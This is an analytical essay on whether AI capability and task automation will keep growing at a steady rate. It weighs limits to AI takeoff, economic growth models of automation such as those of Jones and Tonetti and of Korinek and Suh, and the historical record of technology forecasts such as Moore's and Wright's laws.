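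*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an older essay by a computational neuroscientist, relies on the strict case. It lists limits on computing power, algorithms, data, experiments and the predictability of the world, and argues that any one of them is enough to end exponential growth. Commenters replied that people learn from far fewer examples than language models do, so better algorithms could let models learn more from the same data. The neuroscientist agreed that the limit on algorithms was the weakest part of the argument.

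The essay also shows how hard it is to predict when growth will reach a limit. Its author expected growth to level off at roughly the ability of a very intelligent person who knew everything in human books, and cited forecasts that high-quality text would run out within about a year. One commenter also expected an S-curve, but with a ceiling far above human level. Their agreement that a ceiling exists doesn't help much in predicting the next five years.

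### What each kind of limit would do

A slowdown would most likely come from hardware. AI companies have increased their computing power faster than chips improve by buying a growing share of the world's chips, which they can't do forever. Sourbut expects growth to fall to about fourfold a year and eventually to about 1.5-fold, the pace of hardware improvement. *Exponential increase is the default* puts the end of the rapid expansion in 2030, or perhaps 2028. Progress would halt only if chips also stopped improving and researchers ran out of better algorithms.

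The size of the slowdown depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without a rapid expansion of experiments. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* assumes that they can. It estimates that algorithms contribute a factor of 3 a year and hardware a factor of 1.4, which would raise effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years even if AI's share of the economy stopped growing. With an ε of 0.45, the time horizon would then double about every 13 months. But if algorithmic progress depends on computing power in the way Whitfill and colleagues assume, it would slow too, and the doubling time would be a little over two years.

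A shortage of data would slow progress overall and could halt it in particular fields. Developers can produce almost unlimited practice problems in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. They can't do this for negotiation or nursing, so progress there could stall until somebody collects more examples. Models would keep what they had learned, so a shortage would not reverse progress.

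Economic trouble could slow the trend, halt it or partly reverse it. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* mentions war, a pandemic and disappointing revenue as possible reasons for investors to withdraw. A modest withdrawal would slow the training of new models, and a severe one could halt the training of frontier models. Use of AI could even fall if suppliers raised prices and customers gave tasks back to people. The article ends by asking whether to believe that "what goes up must come down", but its own examples, such as Moore's law, levelled off without falling, so they are a reason to expect a ceiling rather than a collapse.

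Regulation could produce all three outcomes. A limit on computing power would slow progress, a ban on training larger models could halt it, and an order to withdraw a model would reverse its use. The American government has already ordered one model offline, Anthropic's Fable, which returned a few weeks later, in mid-2026 (Zvi, *AI #175*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for a longer pause as soon as possible, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

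### Ord's reasons for expecting a slowdown from 2027

Ord argues that AI companies have three main ways to turn more computing power into better performance, and that all three are getting too expensive. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it tries to solve problems, and training strengthens what worked. Companies can also spend more on inference, the computing done each time someone uses the model, so that the model reasons for longer.

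Pre-training has always had poor returns. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. Companies have done this once, and he doubts they can do it more than one more time. He also expects them to run out of high-quality text.

Reinforcement learning recently produced large gains because companies had spent so little on it before. But Ord estimates that a model learns between a thousand and a million times less information from an hour of reinforcement learning than from an hour of pre-training. In February 2026 he thought companies could scale up reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computing power as pre-training, and then tenfold again. If spending on it grows tenfold a year, that leaves about two years of such growth, which fits his expectation of "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

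More inference raises the cost of every use, so a company can't pay for it once and spread the cost over all its customers. Ord suspects that tests such as METR's will partly hide this problem, because they can show models completing longer tasks even when the cost of completing them has risen enormously. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, so test scores may overstate progress on tasks where it can't.

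OpenAI responds to the worry about cost by arguing that computing power leads to better products, which bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. It reports that both computing power and revenue are tripling each year. Ord doubts that tripling computing power causes revenue to triple, because the returns to computing power are so poor elsewhere. He thinks revenue more likely determines how much computing power OpenAI can afford. That seems right, and it would make the growth of computing power depend on customer demand.

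Ord expects the boost from extra computing power to fall by about half, but he does not predict that the overall rate of progress will fall that much. He accepts that a new way of using computing power could replace the old ones, in which case long-term growth could come from stacked S-curves, as Kurzweil thinks. Ord only denies that anyone can count on the next curve arriving in time.

The evidence since February 2026 has mostly gone against Ord. He expected "a bit of slowdown" that year, but METR found an acceleration at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi reports that several prominent forecasters then moved their dates for transformative AI earlier, and he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far below 50%. But Ord's main prediction concerns 2027 and later. If the acceleration came from buying computing power faster, it may also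 have brought the limits he describes closer.

### A ceiling on the present method

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence however much computing power developers give them, because predicting text doesn't teach a system enough about how the physical world works or how to plan in it. If he is right, more money and data would only bring these models closer to a ceiling below human-level intelligence.

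In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain describes a similar view, that language models mostly match patterns in earlier work and are poorly suited to conceptual leaps. He says others think today's systems have absorbed enough human ideas to design and test successors unlike themselves. The AI researcher Lambert takes a position between these in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to become superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years and to make experiments much easier, but not to become "dramatically different in nature".

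LeCun's claim is difficult to test because "human-level intelligence" doesn't correspond to a score or a task length. A model could keep improving on every existing test and still fall short of it. Despite his criticism of language models, he partly concedes the idea of a general tendency, since he thinks other designs can reach human-level intelligence. In Kurzweil's terms, he is predicting the end of one S-curve and trying to build the next.

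### The pace of organisations

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society through the same slow process as earlier technologies. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. Their argument doesn't require AI progress to slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that people who had come round to their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood it.

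Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He distinguishes four stages: researchers improve models, companies turn them into products, early users learn how to work with them, and organisations rebuild themselves around them. He thinks the last stage takes decades and hasn't really begun, even in software engineering. His main example is the redesign of factories around electric motors, which he says took about 40 years.

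Narayanan applied this to AI research in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart showing how much of that work its model leads. He argues that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and it is unclear whether users are better off. He thinks this is because AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people still do the essential, hard-to-formalise work between tasks. He therefore expects no sudden change even if AI automates 100% of tasks in most cognitive jobs.

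He also thinks that people should keep some of this work for safety, because it gives them chances to notice and correct what AI systems do. Medicine already works this way. A company quoted in Zvi's newsletter says that American regulators have cleared its AI system to adjust medication and order tests, but under a physician's oversight, a requirement that a better model would not remove.

This is a good reason not to infer job losses from a capability curve. But the claim about work between tasks could become impossible to refute. Whenever AI takes over work that people used to do, Narayanan can say that it had become specifiable and count whatever remains as work between tasks. To make the claim testable, he would have to name some of that work in advance and predict that people will still be doing it in, say, ten years.

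The argument also extrapolates from history. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adaptation to take decades mainly because it did for electricity and other earlier technologies. This extrapolation could fail if AI systems helped organisations to reorganise, which electric motors could not do. Narayanan himself says that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, breaks the pattern of earlier technologies.

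### Reversal and published knowledge

The use of AI is much easier to reverse than its capability. A trained language model is a file of numbers, and a company that switches it off can switch it on again, as Anthropic did with Fable. Once a developer has published the file, nobody can recall every copy, and the same is true of research papers. A world that stopped training new models would therefore keep most of its existing capability, as long as people had the chips and electricity to run the old models.

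Knowledge can still disappear when few people have it, as happened with Roman concrete. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, including how they select data and keep thousands of chips working together. If a leading company closed and its staff moved to other work, competitors might need years to rediscover what it knew. They would still have the published research, so the loss would be limited to the newest methods.

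Chips are more vulnerable than research papers because they wear out, and making new ones takes factories and practical skills that no paper fully describes. If production stopped for long enough, machines would do fewer tasks each year, even though everybody could still read how language models work.

The automatable share could also fall even if no knowledge were lost. A model that nobody updates lacks information about new tax rules or new versions of the software it uses. It would still pass the tests it passed when it was new, but each year it could do less of an accountant's or a programmer's current work to an acceptable standard.

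## Whether the theory of general-purpose technologies implies a steady rate

Forecasters who expect steady automation class AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity as a reason to expect decades of slow adaptation. Economists have built formal models of such technologies since the 1990s, but a steady rate of automation mostly doesn't follow from them. If it did, the case for a steady rate would be much firmer. The older models predict slumps and surges, and the newer ones give a constant rate only if the modeller assumes it or something very close to it.

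### Slumps, surges and slow factories

In *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg use a model to explain why a general-purpose technology keeps improving. Suppose chipmakers decide how much to spend on better chips, and software companies decide how much to spend on programs that use them. Better chips make new programs more profitable, and better programs increase demand for chips, so each side's investment raises the return on the other's.

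This mutual reinforcement can also hold progress back, because each side may wait for the other. A chipmaker pays for all of its research but collects only part of the resulting gains, and the same is true of its customers. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that both would tend to innovate too little and too late. The speed of progress then depends on contracts, large early customers and how well each side can guess what the other will do, and nothing in the theory implies that these stay constant for decades.

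Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg derived a cycle from the same idea in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). A new general-purpose technology is of little use at first, because it needs complementary components that nobody has developed yet. Workers leave production to develop them, so output stagnates or falls. Once there are enough components, producers switch to the new technology, and output and wages rise until the next technology arrives. Growth averaged over whole cycles is constant, but only because Helpman and Trajtenberg assumed that new technologies arrive at regular intervals. Kurzweil's succession of S-curves needs the same assumption to produce a steady exponential.

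The economic historian Paul David described a real delay of this kind in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Around 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Factory owners had little reason to scrap steam engines that still worked. The largest gains also came from rebuilding the factory, with lighter single-storey buildings and machines placed in the order of the work instead of along a drive shaft. Productivity growth in manufacturing surged only in the 1920s.

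Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that official statistics miss some of the investment companies make when they adopt a new technology. Suppose a company with 100 employees takes ten off customer service to redesign its work around AI. Its measured output falls by about 10%, because statisticians don't count a better way of working as a product. A few years later the redesign raises output, with no recorded investment to explain the increase. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, like the letter J, even if the company creates value at a constant rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would put American productivity in 2017 almost 16% above the official level.

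A steady rate of *realised* automation is therefore unlikely for a general-purpose technology in its early decades. The theory implies much less about capability, since electric motors could have improved smoothly while factory owners hesitated to adopt them. Disappointing productivity figures are also hard to interpret, because these models predict a slump before a technology transforms the economy, and a technology that never raises productivity would produce one too.

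### A constant rate put in by hand

The standard way to get steady automation in a growth model comes from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, the automation hazard θ (the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year) is constant. If β is the share of tasks that machines do, then

dβ/dt = θ(1 − β), so 1 − β(t) = (1 − β(0)) · e^(−θt)

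If θ is 2% a year, the share of tasks left to people halves about every 35 years and never quite reaches zero.

Aghion and colleagues assume that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one. When machines take over half of the remaining tasks, there are twice as many workers for each task that is left, and since those tasks were holding back total output, output rises. If nothing else improves, then in the long run

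growth of output per person = θ / (1 − σ)

With θ at 2% and σ at 0.3, growth is about 2.9% a year. It stays constant even though machines take over fewer new tasks each year, because each newly automated task matters more when people have fewer tasks left.

The capital share, which is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, rises as machines do more of the tasks. But machines also become abundant and therefore cheap, which lowers the income from each automated task. In the long run these effects balance, so the capital share settles below 100% even as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%.

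Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that automation has gone on for 150 years, through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet, while American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. A constant θ would explain that. However, Jones also mentions a more pessimistic explanation, that growth would have slowed if great inventions hadn't kept arriving. In that case, the steady 2% came from new inventions offsetting a decline, and growth could slow if the next one arrives late.

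More importantly, the model does not explain why θ would be constant. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes automation in the 2019 model as following "an exogenous law of motion", which means that the modellers chose its path rather than deriving it. They could have chosen a θ that doubles every decade or drops to zero in 2030, and the rest of the equations would still work. Because the model assumes a constant θ, citing it as evidence that θ is constant is circular.

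Later work by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) partly fixes this by making automation a result of innovation. As Jones and Tonetti explain, growth in that model can be steady long before automation is complete, because automation raises the capital share while better machines lower it. But growth is steady only if these two effects offset each other, and they may not if machines suddenly start improving much faster.

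### Deriving the rate from the difficulty of tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024) come closer to deriving a constant hazard in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence). They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computing power each task requires. Machines can do every task below a threshold, and the threshold rises as technology improves. The speed of automation depends on how quickly the threshold rises and how many tasks lie just above it.

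In their "business-as-usual" scenario, complexity follows a Pareto distribution, a pattern with a long tail of extremely difficult tasks. If the easiest task has a complexity of 1, the share of tasks still above a threshold I is

remaining share = I^(−λ)

where a smaller λ means a longer tail. If the threshold doubles every d months, the remaining share halves every d/λ months. The hazard is constant because each doubling of the threshold removes the same fraction of whatever tasks remain.

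If the threshold doubles every seven months, roughly as METR's time horizon did between 2019 and 2025, and λ is 0.1, each doubling removes about 7% of the remaining tasks. Task length is only a stand-in for complexity here. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase in what machines can handle, would take about 5.8 years and leave people with half of their tasks.

The result changes if the tail is shorter. If there is a most difficult task, and tasks are spread evenly over the twenty doublings between the easiest and the hardest, machines automate another 5% of all tasks with each doubling and finish after 11.7 years. If complexity is instead lognormal, so that its logarithm follows a bell curve, very difficult tasks exist but become rare so quickly that the hazard keeps rising. The table compares these cases, with the bell curve centred on the tenth doubling and a standard deviation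 of five doublings.

| Doublings of the threshold | Years | Tasks left, Pareto | Tasks left, bounded | Tasks left, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 71% | 75% | 84% |
| 10 | 5.8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 8.8 | 35% | 25% | 16% |
| 20 | 11.7 | 25% | 0% | 2% |

In the Pareto case, every five doublings remove 29% of the remaining tasks. In the lognormal case, the share removed rises from 14% to 41%, 68% and finally 86%. Capability grows at the same steady rate in every case. After almost six years, people would be doing exactly half of the tasks in each case, so an economist who looked only at that number could not tell which future to expect.

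Steady growth in capability can therefore produce steady automation, but only if tasks have a particular distribution, which nobody has measured. Doubling λ to 0.2 would cut the halving time to 2.9 years, while slower growth in computing power would lengthen it. Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies that the time horizon would take fourteen months to double if computing power grew half as fast. If the threshold also took fourteen months to double and λ stayed at 0.1, the remaining tasks would take 11.7 years to halve. Even in the Pareto case, then, the hazard is constant only if the distribution of tasks stays the same and capability keeps growing at the same rate.

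Korinek and Suh's own alternative scenarios show how much depends on the assumption. Korinek and Suh justify a bounded range by arguing that human brains have limits, so the tasks people can do must have a maximum complexity. This seems right about what machines could eventually do, and it means the hazard can't stay constant all the way to full automation. In the summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024), the two bounded scenarios reach full automation within 20 years and within 5. Those dates correspond to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's longer and shorter estimates of when AGI will arrive, so they are inputs to the model and not independent forecasts.

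Another scenario combines a burst of rapid automation with a long tail of tasks that machines never take over, for example because of law or custom. Automation would speed up and then slow sharply, without any change in the growth of AI capability. This may be the most realistic of the four scenarios, but it gives the least support for extrapolating past rates of automation.

### Seventy years of automation, as estimated by ChatGPT

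None of these models measures what the hazard has actually been. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, across American private business, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. This implies a hazard of about 1.6% a year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9% from 1975 to 2000 and 1.7% from 2000 to 2023. On these figures, the economy-wide hazard has been fairly stable for more than seventy years.

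That is probably the best evidence for a law-like trend in realised automation, but the numbers come from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, decided it would be a huge undertaking, and used OpenAI's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate what fraction of each task machines did in various years, and they averaged the answers. They call this a "heroic measurement", and in a disclaimer in their January 2026 version they call it the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate the errors, but the March version has no error estimates yet.

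A language model filling in a table of percentages by decade may well produce a smooth series even where the true history was jagged. Treating the stability of the hazard as a finding would be unwise until someone checks it against factory records or surveys.

The individual sectors also look less law-like than the total. The average hazard was 1.6% in retail trade, 2.4% in motor vehicles and 4.2% in computers and electronics, and in software it rose substantially over time. An aggregate can be steady because its parts happen to offset each other, in which case it may not stay steady when one of them, such as software, becomes much more important.

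Jones and Tonetti also assume that there is no "de-automation", meaning that people never take back a task from machines. They find this plausible because their data cover periods of a decade or longer, and it probably is for most of the tasks on their lists. But because their model can't represent a reversal, their work can't be evidence against one. They restrict their lists to tasks that existed in 1950, which leaves out new tasks for people, such as repairing a computer or entering data into a spreadsheet. The measured hazard may therefore overstate how quickly machines have taken over work as a whole.

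### How much growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the estimated hazard to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and more machines can't account for. Their main equation is

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital share × (growth of machine productivity − growth of worker productivity)

On the right-hand side, "productivity" means how well a machine or a worker does a given task. For private business since 1950, the numbers are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, where 0.35 is the capital share and the other numbers are in percent a year. People have hardly got better at their tasks, and machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. A firm switches a task to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, as the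 machine improves at the task faster than a worker would.

Jones and Tonetti then estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. In agriculture the figure is only 28%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, gives "around half" for the share of economic growth due to automation. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the share depends heavily on what counts as automation and on the year after which machines are assumed to take over no new tasks.

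The central claim that machines improve much faster than people depends even more on ChatGPT. When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on fewer of them, which makes labour look more productive. At the estimated hazard (the rate at which tasks are automated), this effect accounts for 2.4 percentage points of growth a year. That is slightly more than the 2.3% that Jones and Tonetti need to explain on the labour side, so they conclude that people hardly improved. If the true hazard were half as large, about 1.1 points would be left over for better workers and other improvements, and the advantage of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The aggregate data would then give the claim almost no support.

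The argument also relies on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks machines take over first have, on average, high labour costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, tend to be easy for machines, while easy ones, such as walking, tend to be hard. This is a reasonable guess about the past, but language models fit the pattern less well, since they are good at conversation, which people also find easy.

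### Why weak links slow everything down

A weak link is a task that limits total output however well the other tasks are done. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes weak links very important. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and under this assumption, doing all of its tasks infinitely well would raise output by less than 1%. Even infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18%.

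These figures are surprisingly low, but there is some evidence for the mechanism. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. People use far more computing, but it has become so cheap that its share of American business income has shrunk. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other things, businesses would have spent a growing share of income on it.

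However, this evidence comes from computers that people had to operate. The result also depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it were 0.75 instead of 0.3, infinitely good cognitive work would more than triple output. Studies of substitution between capital and labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper bound for the elasticity between tasks.

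### A forecast that keeps changing

For the future, Jones and Tonetti replace the fixed hazard with a feedback loop. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research, which is itself partly automated. In their main simulation, the hazard therefore rises over time, even though the model starts from a past in which it barely changed. So even the theory that best fits the past record doesn't imply that the rate will stay steady.

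The acceleration is very slow. In the January 2026 version, output is 4% higher in 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19% higher in 2060. The figure for 2060 is down to 13% in the March version, and seems to be 15% in Jones's slides from May. Other economists who used models of this kind got quite different results for the next decade. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.7.

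Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as quickly as computers did. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so that date is best read as the point where the model stops being useful. In the simulation, weak links delay explosive growth but don't prevent it if machines can eventually take over all of them.

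Whether growth explodes in the long run depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Below 1, growth settles at some finite rate, and above 1 it explodes. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (growth of worker productivity + automation hazard / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. A hazard of 1.75% instead of 1.7% would raise it to the threshold, and ChatGPT's estimates can hardly be that precise. The result has already flipped, from feedback strong enough for an explosion in the January version to a Φ of 0.95 in the fuller March calculation, with growth that eventually settles at 19% a year. The difference has almost no effect on the next few decades, but it shows how little we can learn from the accounting about where automation ends up.

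In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, the economy stagnates if machines never take over the last 3% of tasks, growth rises steadily if they approach 100% without reaching it, and growth explodes if they automate every task. Yet the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. As with Korinek and Suh's distributions, the long-run outcome depends on the tail of hardest tasks, about which past data provide little evidence.

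### The argument over robots

The slow forecasts come from a belief about weak links, not from doubts about AI itself. Jones accepts that AI capabilities will continue to grow very rapidly, but he thinks economic growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that this belief largely explains why economists and AI researchers have such different expectations.

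Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts that there will be weak links but expects them to be things like energy, and no longer human labour. It argues that if robots can do general physical work as well as people by about 2030, the elasticity between human and automated tasks will stop mattering much, and growth could reach 30% a year by 2040. Growth in the fastest case in Jones's slides reaches 13%.

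The blog's complaint about the data is fair, because Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023 and so contain almost nothing about language models. If AI systems that learn many tasks at once have broken the old pattern, a hazard rate estimated from tractors and spot-welding machines would not reflect the change. But the case for a break rests mainly on METR's graph and other tests of cognitive work, and the blog only asserts that physical tasks follow the same pattern. Two papers on robot dexterity report encouraging results, but those results are still far from a robot that can rewire an old building.

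Jones and Tonetti name rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night as tasks that people will probably do for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. At least this part of the dispute can be checked around then. If AI still lags at running kindergarten classrooms or caring for dementia patients, a defender of the forecast could say that growth doesn't require those tasks, but it would be hard to argue the same about electrical work.

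## How well trends in earlier technologies held

In growth theory, the speed of automation depends on assumptions that nobody has measured, so the record of other technologies may be a better guide to whether a trend will last. Researchers have collected decades of cost figures for products from transistors to beer, and found that extending the earlier trend would have predicted later costs quite well. But the collections contain few failures, and some well-known trends outside them stopped or reversed.

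### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally described the number of components on a chip, but economists also use the name for any cost that falls exponentially with time:

cost after t years = p₀ · e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the initial cost and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost falls. With μ = −0.1, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves about every seven years.

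The engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. In his version, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have already made:

cost = a · X^b

where X is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^b. Engineers call 1 − 2^b the learning rate, and *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it to project the cost of fusion plants. If b is −0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 20%. The usual explanation is that people get better at making things by making them.

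*Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) describes Moore's law as innovation that comes from outside production and Wright's law as innovation that results from production. If every factory closed, costs would keep falling under Moore's law, but under Wright's law they would stop falling. People disagree in much the same way about whether AI progress will depend on the passage of time or on computing power.

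The data seldom show which law is right, because production of a successful technology usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a rate r, so that X = X₀ · e^(rt), Wright's law becomes

cost = a · X₀^b · e^(brt)

which is Moore's law with μ = b · r. Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses 41 years of data on solar panels, in which cumulative production grew by about 37% a year and the price fell by about 11% a year. Cumulative production doubled every 2.2 years, so the price fell by 23% per doubling. A constant percentage fall per year and a constant percentage fall per doubling fit the data equally well.

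Suppose the growth rate of cumulative production then halved. Moore's law would still predict an 11% fall in price each year, but Wright's law would predict only about 6%. After ten years, the price would be 30% of its starting value under Moore's law and 55% under Wright's, which differ by a factor of 1.8. However, solar prices fluctuate so much that a ten-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 anyway, so a decade of slower production in one industry would not reliably distinguish the two laws.

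Recessions don't help much either, because one bad year barely changes cumulative production built up over decades. Under a formula that Lafond and colleagues derived for this smoothing, if production grows by about 10% a year and that growth rate varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points.

Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions when production stops growing exponentially. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) fitted both to the lifespans of satellites. The number of satellites that ended their working lives each year had risen quickly and then levelled off, and the two fitted curves give noticeably different forecasts. The data can't show which is right, because they leave out satellites still in orbit, more than 40% of the total.

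### Forecasting from past dates

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six laws of this kind on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law that uses only annual production, based on the idea that economies of scale lower costs, did worse over short periods. The economist William Nordhaus's more elaborate law, which combines time with cumulative production, fitted past figures well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Its failure is a good reason to distrust elaborate curves that fit a short series closely. The choice between the remaining laws mattered little,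 since forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison between Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies. Their forecasts from Wright's law used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, but were only slightly better than those from Moore's law. They also caution that the correlation between cost and production doesn't prove that production lowers costs, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

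Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested only Moore's law and tried to predict the size of its forecast errors. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift: each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the effect of the shock is permanent. Nagy and colleagues had instead assumed that costs return to a fixed trend line. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the Nagy model predicts that the price will soon fall back to the line, while the random walk predicts that all later prices will be 20% higher than they would have been. The random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

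Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of technological progress up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data. Up to 11 years ahead, they found no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this. Using more past data improved the forecasts, as expected if rates of improvement are fairly constant. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless.

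This is probably the best evidence for extending trend lines in general because, unlike stories about famous predictions, it includes failed predictions as well as successful ones, at least for the technologies in the sample.

### How fast the errors grow

Forecasts from a random walk go wrong because new shocks arrive after the forecast and because the forecaster has only an estimate of the underlying rate.

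Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks to the logarithm of cost. Over τ years, independent shocks add up to a variance of K²τ. A rate estimated from m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. Since the forecaster multiplies this rate by τ, the mistake in it contributes K²τ²/m. Adding the two gives

variance of the forecast error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The shocks matter more when τ is shorter than m, and the mistake in the rate matters more when τ is longer.

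With seven years of data and a five-year horizon, the part in brackets is 5 + 25/7, or about 8.6. The typical error is K times the square root of 8.6, or about 2.9K. If the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same seven years, the expected squared error, measured against that estimate, is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.5 here. The typical error is then about 3.6 times the estimated K.

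The table applies the simpler formula to four of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, using their estimates of K.

| Technology | K | Expected fall in cost over five years | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVC plastic | 0.06 | 1.4-fold | factor of 1.2 |
| Solar panels | 0.15 | 1.65-fold | factor of 1.55 |
| Transistors | 0.24 | 12-fold | factor of 2 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.83 | 67-fold | factor of 11 |

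Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, the size of the shocks, K, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance.

When the AI time horizon was doubling every seven months, it was growing faster than any of these technologies improved. If the same relation held for it, K would be about 0.9. A five-year forecast from seven years of data would then typically be wrong by a factor of 15, or almost four doublings, so AI systems would reach a given task length a little over two years earlier or later than predicted. Farmer and Lafond's actual squared errors were about twice what the simple formula implies, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years bad ones. The same adjustment here would raise the typical error to about three years.

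This is only a rough guide, since the time horizon is a test result and its shocks may be smaller or larger than those of a cost that improves equally fast. But a forecaster who extends the AI trend by five years with a margin of error of a few months claims much more precision than the history of technology supports.

### What kept Moore's law going

The trend people most often cite as a precedent for AI is the growth in the number of components on a chip. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* calls it a "50-year-long winning streak". Mead and Moore noticed early on that smaller transistors improved almost everything at once. Chips became faster, cheaper and more reliable, and they used less power.

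The trend in clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, ended much earlier than the others. Clock speed stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors on one chip, which helps only with work that programmers can divide up. Berleant and colleagues cite clock speed as a measure whose trend ended too soon. By 2000, both clock speed and transistor counts had grown steadily for decades. A forecast that clock speed would keep growing at the same rate would have been badly wrong within a decade, while the same forecast for transistor counts would have been right for much longer.

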